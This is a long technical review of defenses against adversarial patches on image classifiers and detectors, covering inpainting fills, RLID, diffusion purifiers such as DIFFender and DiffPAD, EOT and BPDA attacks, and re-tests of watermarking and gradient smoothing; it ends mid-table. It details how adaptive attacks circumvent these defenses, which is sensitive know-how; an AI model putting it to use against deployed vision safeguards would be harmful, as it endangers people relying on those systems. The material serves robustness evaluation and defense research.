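An inpainter reads the pixels just outside the mask. If the mask is slightly too small, some of those pixels belong to the patch, and the inpainter copies their colors into the hole.

As an example, suppose a scene has a brightness of 0.2 along a single row of pixels. A patch covers pixels 1 to 6, but the mask covers only 2 to 6. The fill works inward from both ends, and each new pixel is the average of the known pixels up to two steps away, weighted by one over the squared distance. This is Telea's method without the slope correction and the other two weighting factors. If pixel 1 has the value v, then pixel 2 becomes (v + 0.25 × 0.2)/1.25 = 0.8v + 0.04. Pixel 3 is then computed from both pixel 1 and pixel 2.

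| Pixel | Role | Result if v = 0.2 | Result if v = 1 | Derivative with respect to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patch pixel that the mask missed | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | Hole | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Hole | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Hole | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 5 | Hole | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | Hole | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

With inpainting, a white pixel that the mask missed at the hole's border brightens three of the five pixels in the hole. If the downstream model is equally sensitive to every pixel, the missed pixel's total gradient is about 3.06, compared with 1 under a black fill. An attack that treats the inpainted content as a constant would compute a gradient of only 1.

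In a real image, each missed pixel is averaged with more neighbors. Suppose the fill advances one row at a time and each new pixel averages the three nearest pixels in the row before, with the same distance weights. A missed pixel then passes half its value to the pixel straight ahead and a quarter to each diagonal neighbor. In the next row its influence covers five pixels, and the largest share is 0.375. The shares in each row still add to 1, so the influence spreads out but its total doesn't shrink until it meets the fill coming from another side.

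The leak is worse when the mask misses a whole edge. If it misses the outermost ring of a 42×42 patch, 164 of the attacker's pixels surround a hole of 1,600. If the inpainter uses only that ring, the attacker's colors fill the entire hole. Averaging blurs fine detail, so the attacker can paint broad areas of color but not an arbitrary pattern. A black fill would leave the attacker only the 164 pixels.

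Widening the mask covers patch pixels left outside its border, as long as the localizer's error is smaller than the added margin. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents APEX, a defense that widens its masks by about 1% before inpainting. Without this step, mAP fell by 1.39 points on patches with abstract patterns, 1.95 on natural-looking patches and 0.98 on infrared ones. Those patches were not optimized to exploit the border, so the losses are weak evidence of how much an attacker could gain there.

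### Neural inpainting

A neural network can restore texture and shapes that a local average can't. *Jujutsu* (2021) filled the hole with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. APEX uses LaMa, a network that fills the hole using context from a wide area of the image. A missed border pixel may therefore affect distant parts of the hole, but its effect is harder to predict than in Telea's method.

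These networks consist mostly of differentiable layers, so an attacker can backpropagate through them. The main obstacle is computing time. On one A6000 graphics card, APEX takes 7.39 seconds per image with the detector YOLOv3, and Wang and colleagues attribute about 30% of that time to inpainting. At that speed, the forward passes alone of a 200-step attack would take about 25 minutes per image. A faster attack could keep the real network in the forward pass and replace it with a simple local average in the backward pass. This would capture the leak near the border but not the network's use of wider context. Diffusion models, such as the one in *DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also add random noise, which the attacker has to average over.

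The inpainting network's input also matters. If the pipeline blanks the masked pixels first, a fully masked patch has no influence on the fill. If the network receives the original image along with the mask, only training discourages it from using the patch, and the attacker has a gradient at every patch pixel even when the mask is perfect. The mask is an input too, so a surrogate for the threshold should ideally include the mask's effect on the inpainted content as well as on which pixels get replaced.

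### RLID, a defense that trains both parts together

Chen and Wei (2023) proposed a pipeline called RLID in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*. Its localizer and inpainter share an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Two decoders use these features to locate the patch. One predicts its region from the unusually strong responses that patches cause in deep layers, and the other predicts its outline, where the patch clashes with its surroundings. A third decoder fills in the hole.

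To help the redrawn area match its surroundings, RLID adjusts it to the mean and standard deviation of a narrow ring around the mask. The formula for this step uses the attacked image, including the patch, as its input. A checkerboard of zeros and ones next to a ring with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 would become a checkerboard of roughly 0.4 and 0.6. The pattern remains at lower contrast, and the later layers have to learn to remove it. As written, RLID therefore lets a correctly masked patch affect the filled area, which a black fill would prevent.

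The inpainter is trained to match the original pixels, produce similar features in a separate VGG19 network, and fool a discriminator. The localizer and inpainter interfered with each other when trained simultaneously with a shared encoder. Chen and Wei therefore trained the localizer first with its own encoder, then used its masks to train the inpainter, and finally fine-tuned each decoder with the shared encoder frozen.

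The RLID experiments used photographs of German traffic signs, with 2,500 training images and 800 test images from 43 classes. The training and test patches came from the same attacks, including LaVAN and AdvP (Brown and colleagues' patch attack). RLID lowered the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy on clean images only from 97.37% to 95.50%.

The table below shows ResNet-50's percent accuracy when patches cover 5% of the image. DW ("digital watermarking") is Hayes's saliency defense, and LGS ("local gradients smoothing") reduces sharp brightness changes in areas that look noisy. The non-adaptive attacks used either one patch for all images or a separate patch for each.

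| Attack | No defense | DW | LGS | RLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP, one patch for all images | 45.12 | 80.25 | 83.63 | 92.88 |
| AdvP, one patch per image | 2.38 | 79.88 | 82.38 | 91.25 |
| AdvP with BPDA | 4.38 | 5.00 | 77.37 | 89.38 |
| LaVAN, one patch for all images | 50.75 | 80.13 | 85.25 | 92.88 |
| LaVAN, one patch per image | 2.63 | 67.88 | 85.25 | 89.13 |
| LaVAN with BPDA | 8.75 | 15.00 | 68.50 | 88.00 |

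DW collapsed under BPDA, and against AdvP it was hardly better than no defense. Chen and Wei reported that LGS lost about seven points and RLID three under BPDA, compared with the attack that used one AdvP patch for all images. They concluded that RLID's robustness to adaptive attacks was excellent. Under LaVAN, LGS lost almost 17 points and RLID almost five.

The attacks with one patch per image seem a fairer baseline, because they leave the undefended classifier at about the same accuracy as the BPDA attacks do. Compared with that baseline, adding BPDA lowered RLID's accuracy by only 1.9 points under AdvP and 1.1 under LaVAN, or about 15 and 9 of the 800 test images.

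This could mean that RLID is robust or that the attack never learned to avoid its localizer. Chen and Wei don't say which part of RLID their BPDA attack replaced or what approximation it used. Neither is obvious, because RLID's encoder and decoders are differentiable and the published design doesn't specify a threshold for the mask. If the attack treated the whole defense as the identity, no gradient passed through the localizer, and the attack would have kept producing the kind of patch that RLID was trained to find.

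Another finding makes it more likely that the BPDA attacks lacked a useful gradient through RLID's outline decoder. RLID's protection dropped sharply when a patch had smoother edges than those in the training set, or a very different shape. With a useful gradient, the attacks should have been able to find smoother edges, since they control every pixel at the patch's border. Yet they barely lowered RLID's accuracy. This isn't proof, because the attacks may have needed more steps or a better starting patch. DW's collapse doesn't settle the matter either, since an attack can break a weak localizer without any gradient through a strong one. The 88% and 89% are best read as upper bounds on RLID's robust accuracy, possibly loose ones.

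### How much does the fill matter?

Chen and Wei also trained a version of RLID that fills the hole with black. It reached 73.88% accuracy against AdvP patches, compared with 92.88% for the full version. Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, found a smaller gain from inpainting. Their defense blacks out 28×28-pixel blocks with unusually high variation, then fills them using a GAN. Across ten patch designs and a set of clean images, the correct class was among the top three predictions for an average of 54% of images without a defense, 70% with black blocks and 79% with inpainting.

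Zheng and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they tried black, gray and inpainted fills in nine defenses for object detectors. Black did better than gray, inpainting helped some defenses and hurt others, and the overall effect was "not substantial". The results depended mainly on the defense, and these defenses differ mostly in how they find the patch. APEX's own tests also suggest that finding the patch well is important. On patches with abstract patterns, removing one of the two heatmaps that guide its localizer cut mAP from 88.46% to 71.36%, while leaving out the wider mask cut it by only 1.39 points.

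The difference probably depends on how much of the information the model needs is under the hole. In a close-up of a traffic sign, a patch can cover the digit that separates one speed limit from another, and an inpainter trained on the same kinds of signs can often redraw it. Sharma and colleagues' square blocks can also remove parts of the object that the patch never covered. A person detector can usually still recognize someone with a black square on their chest, so good inpainting helps it less.

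None of these comparisons reports optimizing a new patch for each fill, so the gains from inpainting may shrink or disappear under an adaptive attack. A network that can redraw a missing digit might also draw the wrong one if a few patch pixels at the hole's border steer it that way, while an attacker can't influence a black fill like this.

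## When must the attack average over randomness?

A removal pipeline that adds noise, or fills the hole with a diffusion model, gives a different output each time it runs on the same image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore replaces the loss of a single run with the average loss over all random outcomes r:

∇_P E_r[L(P, r)] = E_r[∇_P L(P, r)]

The left side is the gradient the attacker wants. The attacker estimates the right side by drawing K random outcomes, computing a gradient for each, and averaging the gradients.

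Attackers use EOT either to make a patch work across many scenes or to handle a defense's random choices. Brown and colleagues used it for the first purpose, to make a sticker. Their classifier was not random, and r was a photograph together with a position, angle and scale for the patch. If the defense makes random choices, r is the noise it adds or the content it generates, and the attack has to average over these even if the patch never moves. A printed patch facing a random pipeline needs both kinds of averaging, while a digital patch at a known position in front of a deterministic pipeline needs neither. An attack whose settings list EOT may therefore not have averaged over the defense's randomness.

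### Averaging alone does not open a threshold

Suppose a pipeline adds Gaussian noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 to a localizer score of 0.6, then removes the pixel if the result exceeds 0.5. The pixel stays only if the noise is below −0.1, one standard deviation below the mean. The expected mask value, which is the probability of removal, is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its slope with respect to the score is about 2.4, so lowering the score by 0.01 makes removal about 2.4 percentage points less likely.

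The average mask thus has a useful slope, but EOT can't recover it. Within each draw the mask is still a hard 0 or 1, so the gradient through it is 0, and so is the average over any number of draws. The equation above fails because it requires a loss with no jumps within a draw. The average mask changes only because a few draws cross the threshold, and the derivative within each draw doesn't account for those crossings.

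Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, turned this into a design rule: a defense should include a non-differentiable step because EOT needs a differentiable one. Xiao and Zheng likewise noted that EOT works only if the attacker can reliably estimate the gradient for each draw. But this is an obstacle only to EOT used by itself. The attacker can put BPDA inside the average:

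```
repeat N times:
    G = 0
    for k = 1 to K:
        r = fresh random numbers
        L = loss(model(defend(paste(P, image), r)))
        G = G + dL/dP        # BPDA at the threshold inside defend
    P = clip(P + alpha * sign(G), 0, 1)
```

In the noisy-threshold example, the straight-through estimator gives a slope of 1 in every draw, so the average has the right sign but less than half the true size. A sigmoid with a temperature of 0.01 gives an average slope of about 2.42, almost exactly the true value. An attack using the same steep sigmoid stalls in a deterministic pipeline, but here the noise moves some scores close to the threshold, where the sigmoid's derivative is large. The average is accurate but has high variance, because about 90% of the slope comes from the one draw in seven that lands within 0.03 of the threshold.

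The attacker can also estimate the slope from function values alone. In a private copy of the defense, the attacker knows the noise n behind each simulated mask M, and the average of M · n divided by the noise variance is again 2.42. Single draws of this quantity have a standard deviation of about 7.4, three times the slope. This spread is manageable for one score, but much less so for a patch with thousands of pixel values.

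### How many draws?

The number of draws an attack needs depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the gradient's mean divided by its standard deviation across draws. If this ratio is 0.1 and the gradients are roughly normal, one draw has the right sign with probability Φ(0.1), or about 54%. Averaging K draws divides the standard deviation by √K, so the probability becomes Φ(0.1√K).

| Draws per step | Chance of the right sign | Correct signs among the 5,292 values of a 42×42 patch |
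|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | about 2,860 |
| 10 | 62% | about 3,300 |
| 20 | 67% | about 3,560 |
| 100 | 84% | about 4,450 |
| 400 | 98% | about 5,170 |

PGD also averages across steps if each step uses fresh draws. With one draw per step, 200 steps move a pixel value a net 16 steps in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of 14. About one value in eight would still have moved in the wrong direction overall. An evaluation should therefore report both the number of steps and the number of draws per step.

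Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, measured the effect of averaging over random draws when attacking DiffPure, a 2022 defense against faint changes spread over the whole image. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model (diffusion purification). On CIFAR-10, a 20-step attack reduced accuracy to 69.0% with one draw per step and 56.0% with ten. With 20 draws per step and 200 steps, accuracy fell to 48.9%. Each extra draw helped the attack less than the one before, while the total computation kept rising. For 1,024 images of 224×224 pixels, the 200-step attack with 20 draws took about seven days on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards.

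Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all draws can weaken an attack. If a brighter pixel raises the loss in half of the draws and a darker one raises it in the other half, the average gradient is close to zero, even though a step in either direction would work in half of them. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are vulnerable.

### Fixed and fresh draws

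Since the attacker can't know which random numbers the defense will draw, the evaluator should score a patch on draws that the attack never used. Reusing a random seed would let the attack fit the patch to one set of noise.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested a DiffPure-type purifier that uses random noise both when it corrupts the image and when it denoises it. Accuracy was 47.3% when the attacker knew none of the noise values, 45.4% when the attacker knew only the corruption noise, 35.3% when the attacker knew only the denoising noise, and 16.8% when the attacker knew both. The 16.8% figure would understate the robustness of a properly randomized defense, but it is the relevant one for a product that always uses the same discoverable seed.

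They conclude that such purifiers resist attacks mainly through randomness and are weak at removing the perturbation. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues also credit randomness with helping patch defenses. This protection may be real. When Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged the attack over 128 known sets of noise, the loss rose much less than when they targeted a single set, so one perturbation could not easily defeat them all. But they used a one-step attack for this comparison, and an attack with more steps might have found a perturbation that worked better across the sets.

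Randomness also complicates the advice to save the patch with the highest loss so far. If each loss comes from a different random draw, the saved patch may have scored highest only because its draw was lucky. It is better to compare the candidates on the same set of draws and then score the winner on new ones.

A robustness score depends on how many tries the attacker gets, which may be more than one, and on how the system combines its runs. Suppose a patch fools the pipeline in 20% of runs. Testing each image once would suggest 80% robust accuracy, but the chance that the pipeline resists the patch in all of ten independent runs is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A printed patch in front of a video camera gets a new try with every frame, because the pipeline draws new randomness each time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes inflated scores for diffusion purification partly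 to inaccurate gradients and partly to tests that run the purifier only once per image. It reports that robustness collapses once an attacker can resubmit the same image. The defender could instead take a majority vote over several runs, which would usually give the correct output against a patch that succeeds 20% of the time.

### Weak gradients in tests of diffusion purifiers

Averaging over many draws helps little if each draw's gradient is inaccurate. A diffusion purifier may call its denoising network dozens of times, and ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every call, which often takes more memory than a graphics card has. Early evaluations avoided this by using either BPDA for the whole purifier or the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward in time. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy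 depends on a numerical solver.

Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that both shortcuts had greatly inflated the scores. When memory ran out, they replaced the many small denoising steps with fewer, larger ones that remove the same total amount of noise, and backpropagated through those. On CIFAR-10, they used 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

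| Purifier | Earlier gradient | Accuracy with earlier gradient | Accuracy with direct backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |

The adjoint and direct attacks on DiffPure both used PGD with EOT, so the 28-point difference between them came from the gradient, not the averaging. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, left DiffPure at 63.6%, well above the 46.8% from PGD with EOT. Liu, Liu and colleagues later found a bug in AutoAttack's version for random defenses that made purifiers look more robust. After they fixed it, AutoAttack gave results similar to PGD but took much more computation.

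*ADBM* (2024) argues that Lee and Kim's shortened process still misses part of the gradient. Gradient checkpointing avoids this by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and *DiffAttack* (2023) similarly saves memory by processing the computation in segments. With checkpointing and the full gradient, Liu, Liu and colleagues got their 48.9% for DiffPure, close to Lee and Kim's 46.8%. Both results indicate that DiffPure's original score was much too high.

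*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a DiffPure variant under an attack from DiffBreak with 20 draws, while two newer purifiers held up much better. The 0.0% isn't comparable with the 46.8% because this attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by how similar the images look, not by a maximum change per pixel.

Some recent tests still use few draws to save compute. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) protected an AI agent that chooses products from images of shop pages. The attacker could alter one product photo by up to 64/255 per pixel. With a purifier that adds a fixed amount of noise, accuracy was 85.0% against an attacker who didn't know the defense and 50.8% against one who did. Adding plain noise without a diffusion model gave 39.6% and 12.1%. The adaptive attack averaged only two draws per step, though the evaluators scored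 it on fresh noise. Lin, Guo and colleagues describe the purifiers' adaptive scores as upper bounds, which seems right because, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, two draws would give the right gradient sign only 56% of the time.

### How their own authors attacked DIFFender and DiffPAD

DiffPure does little against patches. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that a small amount of noise left the patch intact, while a large amount destroyed the rest of the image. At a medium level, the diffusion model restored the scene well but the patch badly, so differences between denoised versions showed where the patch was.

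DIFFender builds its mask by adding noise to the image, denoising it in one step with a text prompt and again with an empty prompt, and taking the difference. It averages three such differences before applying the threshold, which makes the mask less random. In the noisy-threshold example, averaging three scores would raise the expected mask from 0.84 to 0.96. DIFFender then redraws the masked region with a full diffusion process.

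The adaptive attack by Kang and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT and used the straight-through estimator at the threshold. It ran for 100 steps on 512 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier labeled correctly. They don't state in their attack settings how many random draws EOT used or what BPDA replaced in the redrawing stage. The extended version, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), reports the same scores, but its attack settings list only BPDA and the straight-through estimator, not EOT.

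Fu and colleagues tested DiffPAD with a weaker attack. DiffPAD shrinks the image, restores its resolution with a diffusion model, and looks for the region that changed most. It estimates the patch's size from the number of pixels above a threshold, finds the best position for a square of that size, and inpaints that square. Their attack treated this entire process as the identity, so no gradient reached the localizer. They report averages over three runs of each experiment but don't report using EOT. Averaging over repeated runs makes the score more precise but doesn't improve the attack's gradient.

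| | DIFFender | DiffPAD |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | BPDA, with straight-through at the threshold | Identity for the whole defense |
| Draws per step | EOT, number not given | No EOT reported |
| Attack steps | 100 | 100 |
| Clean accuracy, Inception-v3 | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| Under AdvP | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Under LaVAN | 71.9% | 88.3% |

Fu and colleagues suggest that DiffPAD leads DIFFender by 16 points under LaVAN because it locates patches more precisely. The lead could also come from a difference between the attacks. Fu and colleagues copied DIFFender's scores from Kang and colleagues, whose attack used a surrogate at the masking step, but tested DiffPAD with an attack that had no surrogate. The scores therefore don't show which defense is more robust.

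DIFFender's own results also suggest that its attack was weak. With the Swin-S classifier, accuracy was 93.8% on clean images and 94.5% under the adaptive AdvP attack, so an attacker who copied the original pixels into the patch would have done slightly better. The difference is only about four images and could be chance, but the attack clearly had almost no effect on accuracy with this classifier.

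Kang and colleagues argue that the long redrawing process adds randomness, which helps preserve accuracy under adaptive attacks. They compared the full defense with a version that leaves the hole black. On Inception-v3, redrawing raised accuracy by 4.3 points under AdvP and 5.1 under LaVAN, but it also raised accuracy on clean images by 5.1 points. Better image content could explain the whole gain, so this comparison does not show that the extra randomness hindered the attack.

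A stronger test would backpropagate through the localizer, use a shortened diffusion process for the fill, and average over many draws. This would be slow because DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds per image. With 100 steps and 20 draws per step, the forward passes alone would take about 82 minutes per image, or 29 days for 512 images processed one at a time. Until someone runs such a test, the scores for both defenses are upper bounds, and DiffPAD's is probably looser because its attack was not designed to avoid detection.

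## Did the first removal defenses owe their scores to obfuscated gradients?

Two of the earliest removal defenses, digital watermarking and local gradients smoothing, date from 2018. Independent researchers have re-tested both, but not yet DIFFender or DiffPAD. Both 2018 defenses lost most of their accuracy once the attack took the defense into account. Obfuscated gradients explain only part of that drop, and they explain much more of it for watermarking than for smoothing.

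### Digital watermarking

Hayes compared a patch to a visible watermark, which a restorer has to locate and then remove. When the defender doesn't know where the patch is, the defense thresholds a saliency map, cleans up the resulting mask and blacks out the marked pixels. It computes the map by guided backpropagation, which takes the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel, but sets the gradient to zero at any ReLU unit where either the forward-pass input or the gradient itself is negative. To clean up the mask, the defense dilates the marked areas with a 2×2 window and then erodes them, which joins nearby marks. It then discards small regions and repeats the dilation and erosion.

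The published pseudocode has 0 and 1 swapped in the thresholding step. Implemented as written, it would keep the patch and black out the rest of the picture, so anyone re-implementing the defense should check its masks.

Hayes tested the defense on 400 ImageNet images with the VGG-19 classifier. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the defense undid. The targeted patches had to produce a chosen class with 90% confidence, while the untargeted ones only had to produce any wrong class.

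| Patch area | LaVAN, targeted | LaVAN, untargeted | AdvP, targeted ("toaster") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0 | 63.0 | 95.9 |
| 5% | 93.4 | 40.3 | 76.1 |
| 10% | 67.2 | 30.1 | 53.8 |
| 25% | 15.3 | 13.6 | 9.0 |

The defense also misclassified 12% of clean images. VGG-19's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 65.4%, so the 12% appears to be a share of the images the classifier got right without the defense.

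None of these attacks was designed to get past the defense, yet 37% of the smallest untargeted patches did. The defense did worst against the untargeted attack, even though that attack had the easiest goal. Hayes attributed this to weak patches: the untargeted attack stopped at the first misclassification, so its patches influenced the classifier less and stood out less in the saliency map.

### Spreading out the pixels

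Hayes expected an attack on the defended model to stall at the mask because no gradient passes through it. But Hayes also found a way around the defense that doesn't need a gradient through the mask.

The attacker in this bypass knows how the defense works but not its settings, and estimates them during the attack. The attacker picks random pixels within a bounding area and thins out any clusters with erosion followed by dilation, the reverse of the defense's order. The remaining pixels are too far apart for the defense to join, so each marked region stays below the minimum area and the defense discards it. The mask therefore doesn't cover the scattered pixels, and LaVAN can optimize them as usual.

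The attacker changed 2% of the image's pixels in every run. The last column repeats the earlier results for a solid patch that fills the same area.

| Bounding area | Attacks undone, scattered pixels | Attacks undone, solid patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 73.3% | 67.2% |
| 25% | 29.9% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 4.6% | not tested |

The attack that caused the fall from 98.0% to 4.6% could change pixels anywhere in the image, so it was no longer a patch attack. Hayes acknowledged the change of threat model and argued that it was realistic, because someone who uploads an image to an online classifier controls all of it. An attacker confined to a quarter of the image does better by filling that quarter than by scattering pixels across it. The bypass therefore shows that the defense depends on dense clusters of salient pixels, but not that an attacker limited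 to a small patch can avoid creating such a cluster.

### Local gradients smoothing

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) looked for patches in the image itself instead of in the classifier's response to it. Adversarial patches tend to be noisy, with sharp changes in brightness between neighboring pixels. The "gradients" in the defense's name are these brightness changes, not derivatives of the loss.

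The defense measures the change at each pixel in the horizontal and vertical directions, combines the two into a magnitude ‖∇x‖, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 over the image:

g = (‖∇x‖ − min ‖∇x‖) / (max ‖∇x‖ − min ‖∇x‖)

It then divides the map g into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels and sets g to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less. This protects the smoother parts of the scene. Finally, it darkens the pixels that remain:

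x′ = x ⊙ (1 − λg)

The defense clips λg to the range from 0 to 1. With λ = 2.3, the strongest setting tested, any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns completely black. Smoothing is therefore a removal pipeline with a black fill and a partly transparent mask, M = λg.

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 42×42-pixel LaVAN patches cut the Inception-v3 classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. With the smoothing defense, accuracy was 70.9% under attack and 71.1% on clean images, but the patches were made without taking the defense into account.

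Naseer and colleagues also claimed that smoothing resists BPDA. They attacked 1,000 images with 42×42 patches and counted an attack as successful if the classifier chose the attacker's target class. The attack succeeded on 88% of images without a defense, 18% with smoothing, and 73% to 83% with each of four general-purpose filters, including JPEG compression. They concluded that smoothing was by far the most resistant, because it suppresses the noise in the patch almost to zero.

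Digital watermarking came second in this test, at 25.6%, but it isn't clear which version of the defense was tested. The results table lists the version that has to find the patch, while the text describes an attack on the processing step "given the mask location". If the defense had removed exactly the patch area, the patch could not have influenced the classifier, so a success rate of 25.6% would be hard to explain.

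### The 2020 re-test

Chiang and colleagues attacked both defenses again with the original classifiers, VGG-19 for watermarking and Inception-v3 for smoothing. They restricted patches to the corners of the image, as they said the original tests had, and counted any wrong label as a success. Their attack was the iterative fast gradient sign method, which takes repeated signed steps much like PGD. They ran it first without the defense in the backward pass, then with it. The first run came close to the original scores, so their versions of the defenses appear to be sound.

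| Defense | Attack | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Smoothing | Includes the defense | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking | Ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking | Includes the defense | 13% | 8% | 5% |

In their adaptive attack on watermarking, Chiang and colleagues used BPDA with the identity in place of the whole defense. They needed no surrogate for smoothing because they could differentiate its formula directly. The selection of blocks has no useful derivative, but the rest of the formula provided enough of a gradient.

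The ImageNet table has no row for an undefended classifier, but the tests on smaller images include one. In those tests, the attacker could put the patch anywhere, and the scores are averages over three small networks and 400 images.

| Dataset and patch | No defense | Smoothing, defense ignored | Smoothing, defense included | Watermarking, defense ignored | Watermarking, defense included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
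| MNIST, 2×2 | 80.1% | 90.0% | 60.7% | not reported | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 25.4% | 31.3% | 24.2% | 43.3% | 20.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 0.4% | 22.1% | 0.5% | 59.3% | 15.6% |

Under the adaptive attack, smoothing gave no protection in any of these cases, and on MNIST it made the networks easier to fool. Watermarking still helped against the larger patch on CIFAR-10, where 15.6% is well above 0.4%. This could be real protection, or the attack on watermarking could have been weaker because it used a cruder surrogate.

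### Why do the two tests of smoothing disagree?

Patch size doesn't explain the difference between the two papers. Both tested Inception-v3 with 42×42 patches, and Chiang and colleagues reduced accuracy to 14% at that size. Larger patches lowered it further.

The attacker's goal explains some of it. An 18% success rate doesn't mean 82% accuracy, because a patch that made the model label a dog as a teapot counted as a failure if the target was a toaster. Athalye and colleagues point out that hitting a chosen class is strictly harder than causing any error, so defenders should use untargeted attacks to show robustness. But the easier goal was not enough to break smoothing. The attack that left accuracy at 78% was also untargeted, and it failed because it didn't take the defense into account.

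Naseer and colleagues ran the smoothing step in the forward pass but ignored it in the backward pass, which amounts to using the identity as its surrogate. The identity is a poor surrogate here because smoothing can turn a noisy patch almost black.

A patch of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shows how this can mislead an attack. Suppose the stripes alternate between brightness 0.5 − d/2 and 0.5 + d/2, so their contrast is d, and suppose the rest of the image contains both a flat area and an edge of full contrast. Then g = d within the stripes. If the defense selects these blocks, the contrast that reaches the classifier is

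d′ = d(1 − 2.3d)

for d up to about 0.43, and zero beyond that. Suppose the attacker wants d′ to be as large as possible. The true slope is 1 − 4.6d, so an attack that starts from faint stripes raises the contrast to 0.22 and stops there, with d′ ≈ 0.11. The identity gives a slope of +1 everywhere. An attack that follows it keeps raising the contrast, passes the best value, and ends with stripes that the defense blacks out completely.

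This mechanism would explain the low success rate in the BPDA test, but this is an inference, because nobody has attacked smoothing with both the identity and the true derivative using the same goal and patches. The mechanism would also explain Chen and Wei's milder result for smoothing on traffic signs if they too used the identity.

The true derivative can also fail. Clipping makes it zero above a contrast of 0.43, so an attack that starts there has no gradient to follow. Starting from smooth content, such as the original pixels, avoids this.

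The stripes also show a simpler way past the defense, which is to keep the patch smooth. At a contrast of 0.1, the average of g in a block does not exceed the threshold, so the defense does not smooth the stripes and d′ is 0.10, almost as high as the 0.11 that the optimized stripes achieve. Zheng and colleagues likewise note in their 2025 benchmark that adding patch smoothness to the attack's loss makes this defense easier to bypass, because not all patches have sharp differences between pixels.

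### How could the identity break watermarking?

The result for watermarking is harder to understand. Using the identity for the whole defense reduced watermarking's accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 13%, even though the same substitution pushed the pixel deeper into the masked range in the one-pixel defense.

Replacing only the threshold with a surrogate worked in the one-pixel case but would probably have failed here. VGG-19 consists of convolutions, ReLU units, max pooling and linear layers, so each class score is a piecewise linear function of the pixels, with a constant slope within each piece. The saliency map is a version of that slope, so if the defense computes it from the raw class score, the map's own derivative with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. Watermarking therefore blocks the gradient at both the threshold and the saliency map. To get a gradient through both,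 an attacker has to use a surrogate for the threshold and also replace the ReLU units with a smooth function in the backward pass.

Chiang and colleagues don't explain why the identity was enough. A plausible reason, again an inference, is that it let the attack keep changing masked pixels, and each change can produce a new saliency map and a new mask. The identity carries no information about how to avoid the mask, but the mask may miss the patch at some step by chance. For the pixels it misses, the identity matches the true gradient, so the next steps make the patch stronger.

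An attack might not need many attempts. The original test caught only 63% of small untargeted patches. If the defense caught each of five unrelated patches with that probability, it would catch all five about 10% of the time. Patches from neighboring steps resemble one another, so the real odds are worse for the attacker, but an attack of a few hundred steps tries many patches.

The attack may also have succeeded by leaving the mask on the wrong part of the image. Chiang and colleagues observed that watermarking always removes something. If no patch stands out, it removes the pixels that matter most to the correct prediction, which usually belong to the object. A patch that attracts little saliency could therefore cause the defense to erase the object instead. Saving the mask at every step of the attack would show which of the two happened more often.

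### Hidden gradients or a bad detection rule?

Watermarking's original scores were measured on patches made by attacking the undefended classifier, where the gradient was intact, so the defense's zero gradient didn't affect them. The zero gradient supported a different claim, that an attacker who knew about the defense could do no better. That claim failed for untargeted patches in the 2020 re-test, so it did rest on obfuscated gradients.

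Some of watermarking's scores were too high to be its robust accuracy, whether or not its gradients were obfuscated. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. But when Naseer and colleagues ran watermarking on the full ImageNet validation set with Inception-v3, it scored 67.7% on images with 42×42 patches and only 52.8% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues measured 59.3% on images with 5×5 patches and 45.3% on clean images. The patches in these tests helped the defense by drawing the mask away from the object.

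The detection rule also fails against patches made without using the defense. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) made targeted patches for an undefended ResNet-50, then passed the images through the watermarking defense. Each patch covered 14% of the image, and without a defense, every attack in the table succeeded more than 97% of the time.

| Attack | How it makes the patch | Success against watermarking |
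|---|---|---|
| AdvP | One conspicuous patch for many images | 1.4% |
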